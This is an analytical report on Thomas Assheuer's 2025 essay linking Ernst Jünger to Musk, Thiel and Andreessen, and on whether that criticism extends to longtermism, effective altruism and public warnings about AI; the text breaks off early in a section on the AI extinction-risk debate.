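# Thomas Assheuer's criticism of Silicon Valley ideology and its bearing on longtermism, effective altruism and AI warnings

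## Who Thomas Assheuer is and what he has written on these subjects

Thomas Assheuer, born in 1955, is a German journalist and essayist who writes about philosophy, religion, literature and the political right. He was an editor in the Feuilleton, the arts and ideas section, of the Hamburg weekly *Die Zeit* and now works freelance. In December 2025 he published *Faschismus als Endsieg der Evolution?*, an essay on the writer Ernst Jünger and the American technology investors and founders whom Assheuer calls cyberlibertarians, people who want a minimal state and unrestrained technology.

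His targets there are Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Longtermism, effective altruism and much of the alarm about advanced AI have also had a home in the technology industry, so readers may take an attack on these three men as an attack on those ideas too. Whether that reading is right depends on what the terms mean and on what Assheuer has written.

### The terms

Effective altruism is a philosophy and a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. The American magazine *The New Atlantis* defines it by the beliefs that charity should serve the needs of recipients rather than givers, that more good is better than less, and that there should be some way to measure the difference. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it around 2010. According to the philosopher Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism*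 (2023), they began with modest funds and focused on poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms, and groups tied to the movement came to direct more than $400 million a year. Its best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022.

Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that positively influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, or the key one. In the weaker version, the future is one of several causes that deserve serious effort, along with poverty and disease. The stronger version ranks it above them, so a government choosing between higher pensions and foreign aid should look mainly at how each would affect people hundreds of thousands of years from now. MacAskill made the case for general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which also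 appeared in German. The book opens with a thought experiment in which the reader lives through every human life in order of birth, beginning in Africa some 300,000 years ago and reaching the present after about 100 billion lives.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died of it. The concept comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines more capable than people. According to the research centre global dis:connect, Bostrom's 2013 paper on the subject made such risks a separate moral category with absolute priority. Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from this called maxipok, which is to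 maximise the probability of an outcome that is at least OK, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

In this report, AI warnings are public claims that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, gave one of the most drastic in *Time* magazine in 2023, when he called for global limits on AI development, backed if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centres. People can believe such a warning without being longtermists, since a catastrophe within their own lifetime would be bad enough to worry about.

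Transhumanism, finally, is the aim of overcoming human biological limits through technology. Its two stock images are the cyborg, a body merged with machinery, and uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, links this movement to the others. But longtermism is a view about how much the distant future counts, and someone could hold it while detesting transhumanism and wanting the human species to stay exactly as it is for as long as possible.

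### A critic of the far right

Assheuer had long studied German right-wing thought before he wrote about the technology elite. The criminological library catalogue KrimDok lists *Rechtsradikale in Deutschland: die alte und die neue Rechte* ("Right-wing radicals in Germany: the old and the new right") among his books, and its subject headings for his works include the far-right parties NPD and DVU. He later contributed to an anthology on antiliberal thought edited by Ralf Fücks and Christoph Becker. The anthology traces this thought from the jurist Carl Schmitt, the philosopher Martin Heidegger and Jünger to Alain de Benoist in France and Alexander Dugin in Russia, so Assheuer was familiar with Jünger well before the 2025 essay.

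He also writes literary criticism, which often touches on politics. His piece "Ironie? Lachhaft" ("Irony? Laughable") appears in *Christian Kracht trifft Wilhelm Raabe*, a collection that documents the dispute over whether the Swiss novelist Christian Kracht was covertly putting right-wing ideas into his fiction.

Assheuer's method is easiest to see in an essay unrelated to Silicon Valley, *Christliche Kultur im wehrhaften Staat* ("Christian culture in the state that can defend itself"), published in July 2026. It is about Wolfram Weimer, Germany's minister of state for culture, who had excluded three bookshops from a national prize without telling them exactly what they were accused of. Assheuer spends little time on the affair and concentrates on Weimer's own books, which other critics had dismissed as thin. He agrees that they are thin but reads them closely because he finds in them a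 measurable, if heavily diluted, dose of bourgeois conservative thinking.

Assheuer concedes that Weimer knows what biblical monotheism implies, which is that every human being is made in God's image and has the same dignity, and that the slogan of the French Revolution turned the command to love one's neighbour into politics. He calls this historically correct but objects that Weimer then takes it back. In his later prose, Weimer celebrates family, blood, tribe and nation, and treats religion as a means of holding a people together and raising its willingness to work and perhaps its birth rate. Assheuer calls the result a "nationale Funktionsreligion", a national religion valued for its usefulness. He adds that Heinrich Heine would have said the minister was turning faith into the "identitätspolitischen Karrengaul des Bürgertums", the middle class's carthorse for identity politics.

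Assheuer contrasts this with the biblical Exodus, which he understands as an experience of universal freedom. The covenant with God promises a just life, goes beyond every "rooted" culture and forbids a society to settle its conflicts by sacrificing scapegoats. It therefore remains in tension with any state that asserts itself, and Assheuer does not want the tension resolved. He follows the philosopher Christoph Menke, who found the same dilemma in the early Zionist Moses Hess. Hess thought that the Jews had a right to a state like any other people, and that this state would have to keep turning against itself in the name of Jewish freedom. Assheuer concludes that people today are obliged both to defend the state of Israel and to criticise a government that breaks international law.

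The essay also compares Weimer with Schmitt, who later supported the Nazi regime. Schmitt held that political concepts are secularised theological ones and that a state cannot last without a unified spirit among its citizens. He also described European history as a decline in which the centre of intellectual life moved from theology to metaphysics, then to morality, and finally to economics and progress. Assheuer finds the same demand for unity and the same lament over decline in Weimer, and he places the minister's views on art in a line with those of the sociologist Arnold Gehlen, the art historian Hans Sedlmayr and Jünger.

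The evidence for this intellectual lineage is partly solid, since Assheuer quotes Weimer's books with page numbers and can show that Weimer recalls Schmitt's thesis about politics and religion. Elsewhere he has only a resemblance. He writes that Schmitt "seems" to have supplied Weimer with the idea of neutralisation, the draining of religious conviction from public life, and he finds it odd that Weimer never mentions Gehlen. Such a resemblance can show that two people think alike, but not that one learned from the other, and still less that the later writer accepts everything the earlier one believed.

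In the essay, Assheuer also treats the lament over a godless, disenchanted modern world as a theme of the antiliberal right, and he describes Schmitt's story of decline as an attack on the legitimacy of modernity. He allows that Schmitt may have found a weakness in liberalism, though from false premises. Assheuer's own standard is a universal morality in which every person is owed the same respect, and his argument is not an objection to science or to modern life as such.

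### Habermas and the Sloterdijk affair

Assheuer's views seem close to those of Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who defended modernity as an unfinished project of reason and democracy, but Habermas's influence on him is harder to document. In the essay on Weimer, Assheuer mentions Habermas as one of several thinkers whom the minister dismisses as relativists. He defends the others, pointing out that Max Horkheimer defended the doctrine of original sin, that Theodor W. Adorno held on to the idea of resurrection, and that Jacques Derrida was dismayed that Western thought had cared more about being than about the ethics of the other. He makes no such case for Habermas, and he bases his own argument on Menke and the Exodus.

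Assheuer and Habermas were publicly linked once, in a dispute over technology. In the summer of 1999 the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk gave a lecture, "Rules for the Human Park", in which he asked what might tame human beings now that humanist education had lost its force, and discussed genetic engineering as part of his answer. Assheuer attacked the lecture that September in *Die Zeit*, under the headline "Das Zarathustra-Projekt", as a call for the genetic revision of humanity. Sloterdijk replied in the same newspaper with open letters to Assheuer and Habermas, accusing Habermas of having stirred up the campaign from behind the scenes. Habermas rejected the accusation. Even if he had prompted the article, that would not show where Assheuer got his ideas.

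Sloterdijk's defenders objected that the lecture raised a question and made no proposal. The objection matters because Assheuer's reading depended on treating a provocative philosophical text as a programme. Of his articles in *Die Zeit*, the one on this lecture comes closest to transhumanism, since it deals with the technical alteration of human beings. It has no bearing on longtermism, a term that came into use almost two decades later, and Sloterdijk belonged to neither movement.

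### What is missing from the record

No essay by Assheuer in *Die Zeit* has been found on longtermism, effective altruism, the FTX collapse, MacAskill, Bostrom, Musk, ChatGPT or the prospect of extinction through AI. Such essays may still exist, because an editor at a weekly writes a great many pieces over the decades, and the headline of a Feuilleton essay often doesn't indicate its subject.

His general outlook is a poor guide to what such an essay would have contained. He dislikes thinkers who put usefulness above principle, so he might have opposed a movement that measures good deeds by their results. But he is also a universalist and might equally have been drawn to it, since effective altruists refuse to rank a stranger abroad below a neighbour, which is close to what he finds lacking in Weimer. The best source for his views on the technology elite is his essay of December 2025. According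 to Blätter's summary (2025), the nationalist and ultra-libertarian wings of Donald Trump's following are linked by Ernst Jünger, who, like Musk, saw the coupling of human and machine as the point towards which evolution is heading.

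## The 2025 essay on Ernst Jünger and the technology elite

Assheuer opens with a new friendship he finds hard to explain, between Elon Musk and Germany's nationalist right, above all the party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). The nationalists adore Musk, but they dream of soil, origins and pure Germanness, while he builds rockets and brain chips. He also comes from the United States, which they accuse of cutting Germany off from its cultural roots.

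A common enemy only partly explains the alliance. Both camps hate what they call the old system, the Americans because it holds back technology and the Germans because it holds back the will of the people. But an alliance based on that alone should fall apart soon after its victory, because the cyberlibertarians want a minimal state and the nationalists want as much state power as possible. An AfD policy adviser whom Assheuer cites takes Vladimir Putin's Russia as his model.

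Assheuer therefore looks for a deeper bond. He finds a clue in Italy, where allies of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni have promoted lavish exhibitions on Futurism, the movement around the poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti that glorified machines and struggle. He suspects that the European right has no vision of the technological future and wants to borrow one from Silicon Valley. In his view, Ernst Jünger had set out such a vision long before.

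### Jünger's worker

Jünger (1895–1998) made his name with *In Stahlgewittern* ("Storm of Steel"), his First World War diaries. Assheuer is more interested in *Der Arbeiter* ("The Worker"), published in 1932, the last full year of the Weimar Republic. The book is about the trench soldier carried over into industrial life rather than labourers and their struggles. Jünger's worker is a hardened type who welcomes the machine and considers it a joy to be sacrificed.

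This figure rests on a theory of technology. Jünger believed that a hidden centre behind the whole world of machines drove the discoveries of scientists and the inventions of engineers, and he called technology the symbol of a superior power. He thought this power produced both living things and machines, so nature and technology were not opposites and the line between human and machine was an illusion. In his view, history was heading towards a merger of humans and machines in an "organic community", whose members would use their devices as unthinkingly as an animal uses its organs. One example Assheuer takes from Jünger is the Japanese torpedo steered into its target by a soldier inside, who dies in the explosion.

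Jünger also had a remedy for people's fear of such a future. He regarded the human being as a *Bildertier*, an animal that lives on images and panics when they no longer help it make sense of the world. Myths would have to reconcile the frightened masses with the technology around them, so the merger would join human, myth and machine. A milder version of this idea appears in his late novel *Eumeswil* (1977), whose melancholy hero consoles himself with a device that shows him scenes from history.

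Assheuer concludes that anyone who sees every invention as a gift of evolution has no reason to ask whether society wants it. On this view, politicians and investors need not justify the invention, and voters can only adapt. He writes that Jünger wanted to put technical progress beyond social control in this way. Jünger also promised conservatives that they would get back a world full of myth if they stopped fighting technology and let it wear liberalism down until it collapsed. This solves the opening puzzle, since the nationalist gets his community, the engineer gets to work without restrictions, and liberal democracy is an obstacle to both.

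Jünger wrote of a superior power, and Assheuer himself adds that people today would call it evolution. Unlike evolution as biologists understand it, Jünger's power has a hidden centre and a goal. Calling it evolution makes Jünger's metaphysical doctrine sound much closer to Californian talk of competition and natural selection than it is.

### Halved modernity

Assheuer argues that Jünger and the American technology elite fetishize modernity's technical possibilities and disdain its democratic and cultural achievements, including the rule of law, open debate and the individual who can say no. He also argues that both want everything to go faster, and he links Jünger's call for more force and speed in the processes already under way to the Silicon Valley motto "Move fast and break things".

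Of the three Americans, Peter Thiel fits the charge best. In January 2025 he compared liberal America to an "ancien régime", the old order that the French Revolution overthrew. In 2009 he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Deimann (2025), in *Techno-Faschismus*, treats that sentence as the first time a technology investor openly said what many were thinking.

Assheuer's case against Musk consists of scattered details. He mentions Musk's company Neuralink, which works on connecting brains to computers, and describes its distant goal as a godlike superintelligence and eternal life. He adds that Musk recommends *In Stahlgewittern*, takes the Roman dictator Sulla as a model and has called compassion the greatest weakness of Western civilisation.

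Assheuer accurately quotes passages from Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). In them, Andreessen says he believes in competition because he believes in evolution, and in evolution because he believes in life. He praises aggression and strength, and he names as an enemy Friedrich Nietzsche's Last Man, the comfortable person who no longer risks anything. He also paraphrases Marinetti's line that beauty exists only in struggle.

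But Assheuer leaves out that Andreessen counts authoritarianism among his enemies, professes the "enlightenment values of free discourse" and writes that technologically strong liberal democracies protect liberty and peace. The omission matters most where Assheuer quotes the line that anyone with a positive attitude and a laptop can contribute, which he takes as a call for the timid to accept the inevitable. In the manifesto, the line belongs to a passage in which Andreessen calls technology universalist and indifferent to ethnicity, race, religion and national origin, a view that a blood-and-soil nationalist could hardly accept. Andreessen is angry at regulators, planners and unelected experts, and he may well underrate what democracies need them for, but he doesn't attack elections.

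### Strauß and Habermas

Assheuer places the German writer Botho Strauß, an admirer of Jünger, between Jünger and the present. In Assheuer's view, Strauß adapted Jünger's programme to the digital revolution. In *Beginnlosigkeit* (1992), Strauß wrote that technology was becoming more organic and would finally converge with nature. He called the critical subject the most insolent lie of reason. He also imagined an "Akrolog", a tent of networks stretched over all of society, in which a cult of technology would in time eliminate even the slightest dissent.

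Assheuer ends his essay with a passage about fascism from this book. Strauß wrote that European fascism had combined a fascination with technology and a return to myth, but too early, before people had the cybernetic means to synchronise the two. He expected them to come together again. Assheuer concludes that, "less cautiously put", fascism is the final victory of evolution.

Strauß did not put it that way. He called the first encounter dangerous and associated it with horror and political megalomania, though Assheuer is right that he described its return without visible alarm. Assheuer asks in his title whether fascism is evolution's final victory, and by the last line he asserts that it is. He gives no sign that Musk, Thiel or Andreessen has read Strauß. He can use Strauß to show that Jünger's programme lived on in German literature, but not to show how it might have reached California.

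In the passage from *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"* (1968), Habermas feared that technical elites might one day try to control society as engineers control nature. They would detach behaviour from norms, which depend on language, and steer it by direct physical or psychological influence. A speed limit is a norm because drivers can ask for the reason, break the rule or campaign to change it. Drivers lose those choices if their cars cannot exceed the limit, even if the traffic moves at the same speed.

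Assheuer calls Habermas clear-sighted and relies on him much more openly here than in his essay on Weimer. Habermas wrote of a society that stabilises itself in a way "analogous to instinct", and Assheuer uses the same term for Jünger's myths and Strauß's networks. Following Habermas, he objects to the merger of human and machine mainly because it would mean the loss of a public that can give reasons and refuse. But Habermas considered the danger unrealistic in 1968, and his fear is not evidence of what Musk or Thiel intends.

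### The enemies of those who warn

Jünger wanted to calm people's fear of technology, whereas Andreessen and Thiel, according to Assheuer, attack the people who spread it. Assheuer writes that Thiel is afraid of *Angstkommunikation*, the communication of fear. Thiel expects panic over nuclear war or ecological disaster to set off irrational reactions and block technical progress, so he treats the people who warn of these dangers as worse than the dangers themselves. He sees in them the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian prophecy appears before the end of the world, and who will promise peace and security to set up a world state.

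Thiel's interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in June 2025 largely supports this. In the excerpts in The New World's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, Thiel says that people's default answer to existential risks is "one-world governance" and that the Antichrist would take over by talking about Armageddon nonstop. He thought the most likely candidate today was someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Joe Lonsdale, who founded the data company Palantir with Thiel and is sympathetic to the argument, quotes him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* as also saying in the interview that the Antichrist would talk about "existential risk nonstop" and use it to demand regulation.

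Assheuer is only half right about Thiel's motive. Thiel does worry about stagnation, but he mainly fears that frightened people will accept a tyranny. He explained his reasoning in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024. Two novelists of the early twentieth century, Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, had imagined the Antichrist as ruler of the world without explaining how he came to power. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb provides the explanation, because people who expect annihilation will give up their freedom to avoid it. He pointed to Nick Bostrom, who has written that the most dangerous technologies call for effective global governance. Thiel said such a government would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere to stop anyone from programming a forbidden AI.

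In the same Hoover Institution interview, he said that people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but more about the Antichrist because nobody else does. He granted that the new technologies are dangerous but thought stopping them would be more dangerous, since a society without growth fights over a fixed pie and drifts towards totalitarian rule.

Thiel's argument is weakest in its step from regulation to world government. States have banned most nuclear tests and phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and no world state followed. A ban on advanced AI might need far more intrusive inspection than either, so his worry about surveillance deserves an answer. But he would have to show that no limited treaty could work. He also communicates fear himself, having lectured for hours on a coming world tyranny.

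Assheuer mentions nuclear war and the environment in this connection but not AI. Yet Thiel had already attacked people who warn about AI. In lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, he called Bostrom, Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky "legionnaires of the Antichrist", as Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reported that October. A year earlier he had told the Hoover Institution that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, even "as an effective altruist".

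Thiel went further in 2026, when he and Sam Wolfe published a second essay on the subject in the religious journal *First Things*. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) says they portray climate activists and AI safety researchers as unwittingly helping a future tyrant by building the treaties and regulatory bodies he would need. Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't make the argument false, and Lichtenberg himself doesn't think the theology is insincere. His more serious objection is that if those who propose a rule are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether the rule is a good one. Assheuer makes much the same complaint when he says that the technology elite wants to replace democratic decisions.

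Assheuer also makes the connection with AI in Andreessen's manifesto less clear. According to him, Andreessen distrusts anyone who uses words such as "Risiko" (risk), "precautionary principle", "sustainability" or "tech ethics". In the manifesto itself, Andreessen lists twelve names for what he calls a campaign of demoralisation, and the first is "existential risk". The word "risk" appears in the list only in that phrase and in "risk management". Elsewhere he writes, "We believe in risk, in leaps into the unknown." Assheuer's shortened version thus makes Andreessen seem averse to the word "risk" when he in fact celebrates risk, and it drops the term that links his list to Bostrom and to AI warnings.

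Andreessen also says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. But he then describes the people who hold those ideas as suffering from resentment and rage, so Assheuer has some grounds for saying that Andreessen distrusts the people too. Both investors oppose AI warnings more directly than the essay shows.

### Influence or resemblance

In his subtitle Assheuer calls Jünger the *Stichwortgeber* (cue-giver) of the cyberlibertarians. This claim of influence calls for evidence that they read him, quoted him or learned from someone who did. Such evidence exists for Marinetti, whom Andreessen both paraphrases and lists among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Jünger is not among the more than fifty names on that list, which include Nietzsche and the far-right philosopher Nick Land, but also Bertrand Russell, Ada Lovelace and Andy Warhol.

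The only evidence linking the technology elite to Jünger himself is Musk's recommendation of his war diaries, *In Stahlgewittern*. Many people read that book as a record of the trenches without wanting to abolish liberal society. Assheuer remarks that *Der Arbeiter* would suit Musk's ideology far better, and so all but concedes that Musk has never recommended it.

Assheuer hedges most of his comparisons. He calls Jünger the missing link between the European right and the cyberlibertarians "mit etwas Übertreibung" (with some exaggeration). He doesn't want to overstrain the parallels, introduces one of them with "coincidence or not", and says that Andreessen writes as if he had read too much of *Der Arbeiter*. But after describing Jünger's fusion of human, myth and machine, he says without qualification that Musk thinks exactly the same today. Nothing in the essay supports so strong a claim.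 Neuralink is evidence that Musk wants to join brains to computers, a transhumanist aim, but not that he wants myths to hold society together or citizens who are happy to die for it.

One of the verbal parallels Assheuer draws is the phrase "peace and security", which both Thiel and Jünger's worker scorn. Assheuer takes this as a sign that Thiel is infected by the ideological fever of the 1920s. But Thiel told the Hoover Institution that he got the phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which was written almost nineteen centuries before *Der Arbeiter*.

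The suggestion that Thiel wants benevolent autocrats, perhaps a new Alexander the Great, to replace democracy is also shaky. Assheuer takes it from an essay by Paul Leslie, a former fellow student of Thiel's. In the Hoover Institution interview, Thiel described Alexander as a prototype of the Antichrist and agreed with Lord Acton that absolute power corrupts absolutely.

The political objection does not depend on this intellectual ancestry. If someone argues that technology should escape democratic control because evolution requires it, the argument is bad whether or not he has read Jünger. The word "fascism" is harder to defend without the ancestry, because many people who are hostile to regulation have no wish for an organic community or a cult of sacrifice.

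### Andreessen's case for speed

Andreessen also makes an economic argument, which Assheuer never considers. He writes that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth in the long run. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create and the rest goes to society.

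Andreessen applies this argument to AI, which he expects to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He therefore believes any slowdown would lead to more deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder".

This is a justification by results, which Assheuer says the technology elite thinks it can do without. It is right that delay has victims too, though nobody can name them. But it must also count the people a technology harms by arriving too early. Drug trials keep working medicines from some patients for years. Regulators accept this because trials also stop drugs that would have killed people, and nobody calls them murderers for it. How much caution AI deserves depends on how likely and how large its harms are, and nobody could correct a mistake that led to extinction. Andreessen never estimates those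 harms, and by calling delay murder he makes it seem indecent to weigh them against the benefits. Assheuer's complaint about him is fair on this point.

### A different ancestry

Other critics of the technology elite do not draw on Jünger. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) traces Thiel's thought to authors he discusses by name in "The Straussian Moment", an essay he wrote for a 2004 conference at Stanford. Thiel argued that the Enlightenment had secured peace by setting aside the great questions about human nature, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made this impossible to sustain. He took from Schmitt the idea that politics means telling friend from enemy, but thought that a West that accepted this would have to lose either the war or its identity. He found an alternative in the philosopher Leo Strauss, who held that a decent society sometimes does what survival demands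 and keeps quiet about it.

Thiel ended by advising Christian statesmen to side with peace in every close case. Leslie considers this a decoy. He finds the real message in a German quotation in which Oswald Spengler, the author of *The Decline of the West*, announces the coming of Caesar-like rulers. Liberties points out that Leslie overlooked a footnote in which Thiel translates the passage but omits the part about Caesarism. Liberties also warns that searching for hidden meanings can make almost anything plausible, and considers the search unnecessary because Thiel openly described a "deadly race between politics and technology" in a 2009 essay and wanted technology to win.

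This account has better evidence than Assheuer's, and it partly supports him. Schmitt and Spengler belonged to the same German revolt against liberalism as Jünger, so Thiel did draw on that tradition, but through them rather than Jünger. We learn little about Musk or Andreessen from this account.

Deimann looks for the origins of the whole group in America. In Davos in 1996, the Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow presented a declaration of independence for cyberspace, which told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty over it. According to Deimann, the technology elite had little reason to doubt liberal democracy while business went well, and some of its members turned against it only after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Deimann is no gentler than Assheuer and calls the outcome "techno-fascism", but he explains it by libertarian ideas, money and a series of crises.

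## Whether the criticism applies to longtermism, effective altruism and AI warnings

Assheuer is not known to have written about longtermism, effective altruism or AI warnings, so applying his criticism to them is an inference he might not accept. Other writers have made the connection in the German media. In an essay that opens with "KI wird uns alle umbringen!" ("AI will kill us all!"), Julian Müller looked to effective altruism and longtermism for the intellectual background of the excitement about AI. Menhard, in *An odd and peculiar ideology* (2023), interviewed the philosopher Émile Torres, who considers longtermism a dangerous ideology.

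### The argument and its arithmetic

The case for longtermism rests on three claims: future people count, there may be very many of them, and people alive today can improve future people's lives. MacAskill set out these claims in *Three Sentences That Could Change the World* (2022), an essay for *The New York Times*.

The modest claim that future people count is hard to deny. A company that buries poison that will leak in 200 years wrongs the people who drink it, even though none of them is alive yet. Longtermists usually go further and hold that additional people make the world better if their lives are good enough. Crary points out that in doing so they reject the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that what matters morally is how well people live, not how many of them there are. Extinction is a catastrophe for the people who die in it even if neutrality is correct, but if neutrality is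 wrong, the loss also includes everyone who would have lived afterwards.

The number of future people depends on whether humanity ever leaves the Earth. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposed that about 10 billion people could live around an average star, and he put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at roughly 10 trillion. Multiplying the two gives 10²³ people. He called this the more conservative estimate because it leaves out minds simulated on computers.

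Torres based a well-known objection on this number in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021). Suppose you could either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit 0.00000000001 per cent of those 10²³ possible people. That percentage is 10⁻¹³ as a fraction, so the second option would benefit 10¹⁰ (10 billion) people, ten times as many as the first. According to Torres, a longtermist has to choose the second option.

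Torres reports Bostrom's figure correctly. If anything, the example is too mild, since Bostrom meant the population alive at one time, and the total over billions of years would be far larger. But longtermists reason about small changes in the probability of a catastrophe, not about a guaranteed benefit for 10 billion people in the distant future, which nobody ever gets to choose. In a 2021 paper that Torres quotes, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill assume 10¹⁴ future lives and a reduction in the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point. They count this as equal to saving a million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴).

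They also estimate that every $100 spent on making superintelligent machines safe is worth a trillion lives, if 10²⁴ people could still come into existence. The assumption behind this estimate is fairly modest, even though the result sounds mad. It is that $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion or, if the effect grows in proportion to the money, that a billion dollars lowers it by one in 100,000. But nobody can measure such an effect. Guessing one in 100,000 instead of one in ten million multiplies the estimated value of the work by a hundred, and no experiment could show which guess was better.

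With numbers this large, even gross mistakes are easy to miss. Torres quotes a later calculation in which Bostrom gives a future of 10⁵⁴ conscious beings a 1 per cent chance. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. The figures, as Torres gives them, multiply to 10³², a trillion times more. Bostrom's conclusion would be the same either way, which is a good reason not to use such a calculation to choose between two actual grants.

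In *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), the philosopher Kieran Setiya describes a choice between saving a million people today and reducing the chance of premature extinction by 0.0001 per cent. The second option gives a one-in-a-million chance of saving at least 8 trillion lives, or at least 8 million on average. Someone who simply maximises expected well-being must therefore let the million die.

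Not all longtermists accept so strict a calculation. MacAskill defends the weaker version of longtermism in *What We Owe the Future*, though Crary notes that he argues for the stronger one in his scholarly work with Greaves. Bostrom argued that existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. He also considered the view that we have duties only to people who are alive or will be born anyway. On that view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person then living, which he placed in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Extinction would then be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". He added that this changes if some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the colonisation of space, because they would have much more to lose and also a reason to hurry.

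The remaining claim is that people today can improve the distant future. Persson and Savulescu object to MacAskill's arguments for it in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024). Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, doubts that we live at a unique turning point in history. In a passage quoted by Crary, he says that helping people out of poverty and into education is about as likely as anything else to steer history well, and will have been worth doing even if it doesn't. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to shape people's values a thousand years from now. It is a weaker reply to those who want to prevent extinction, because extinction is permanent, provided that the danger is real and somebody knows how to reduce it.

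### The collapse of FTX

Most people first heard of these ideas when Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX went bankrupt. MacAskill had met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and advised him to take up "earning to give", which means choosing a well-paid career to donate much of the income. MacAskill later became an adviser to FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund. According to Crary, the fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised. About $7 million more went to fellowships, prizes and similar projects at organisations connected with him.

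FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, a day after MacAskill and the fund's other advisers resigned. MacAskill then said publicly that if FTX had deceived its customers, those responsible had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. He pointed out that the movement had long warned against doing harm for a greater good. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

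The fraud doesn't refute any of MacAskill's three claims, because the number of people who may live in the future doesn't depend on who paid for the research. But it is relevant to judging the movement's institutions. Crary cites reporting that effective altruists had debated Bankman-Fried's ethics as early as 2018, years before they lost his money. The case could also count against the doctrine if he stole because he calculated that his donations would do more good than the theft did harm. A morality that judges actions by their results is more open to this kind of reasoning than one with fixed prohibitions, so MacAskill's warnings against it matter. However, one case can't show how often people who believe in longtermism behave this way.

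Crary calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow". She thinks longtermism would be just as corrupt if all its donors had earned their money legally.

### The deflection charge

Crary mainly objects that longtermism draws attention away from present misery and leaves the economic system that causes much of it unexamined. Longtermists ask whether global heating would end humanity or "only" kill billions, and treat the second case as less urgent. But people are already dying and losing their homes because of global heating, disproportionately in Indigenous and formerly colonised communities. She also thinks longtermism flatters the rich by encouraging them to see themselves as saviours of the world without asking where their wealth came from.

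Torres makes a similar charge with different evidence. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances research on existential risk, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario in which warming kept reinforcing itself. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in 1,000 and from superintelligent machines at one in ten. Bostrom called the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that one can often ignore an action's effects in the first hundred or even thousand years, except as "tie-breakers".

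Torres's harshest example is a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who argued that saving a life in a rich country is, other things being equal, substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more productive and innovative. Beckstead later added a note, which Crary mentions, denying that lives in rich countries are worth more in themselves and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. He backed away from the practical conclusion but, as Crary says, did not withdraw the reasoning.

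The charge accurately describes what strong longtermism asks for, since a doctrine that uses the next hundred years as a tie-breaker ranks present suffering below the far future. Its defenders can reply that a low place on a list of extinction risks doesn't make something unimportant, and Ord does say that climate change could become very bad. Effective altruists also ask how much good the next dollar will do, so they may give lower priority to a problem that already attracts many donors without considering it minor. But Crary has a good answer on climate change. Ord himself thinks that environmental damage could cause political instability and so make other catastrophes more likely, and it is unclear why this indirect danger should matter less than a direct one.

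It is harder to establish that longtermism takes money away from the poor, because nobody knows what the donors would have done if they had never heard of it. The money the Future Fund gave to an institute in Oxford didn't buy mosquito nets, but without longtermism the donors might have spent it on themselves.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

The dispute over AI is mainly about public attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI was causing harm today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how the public judges risks, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

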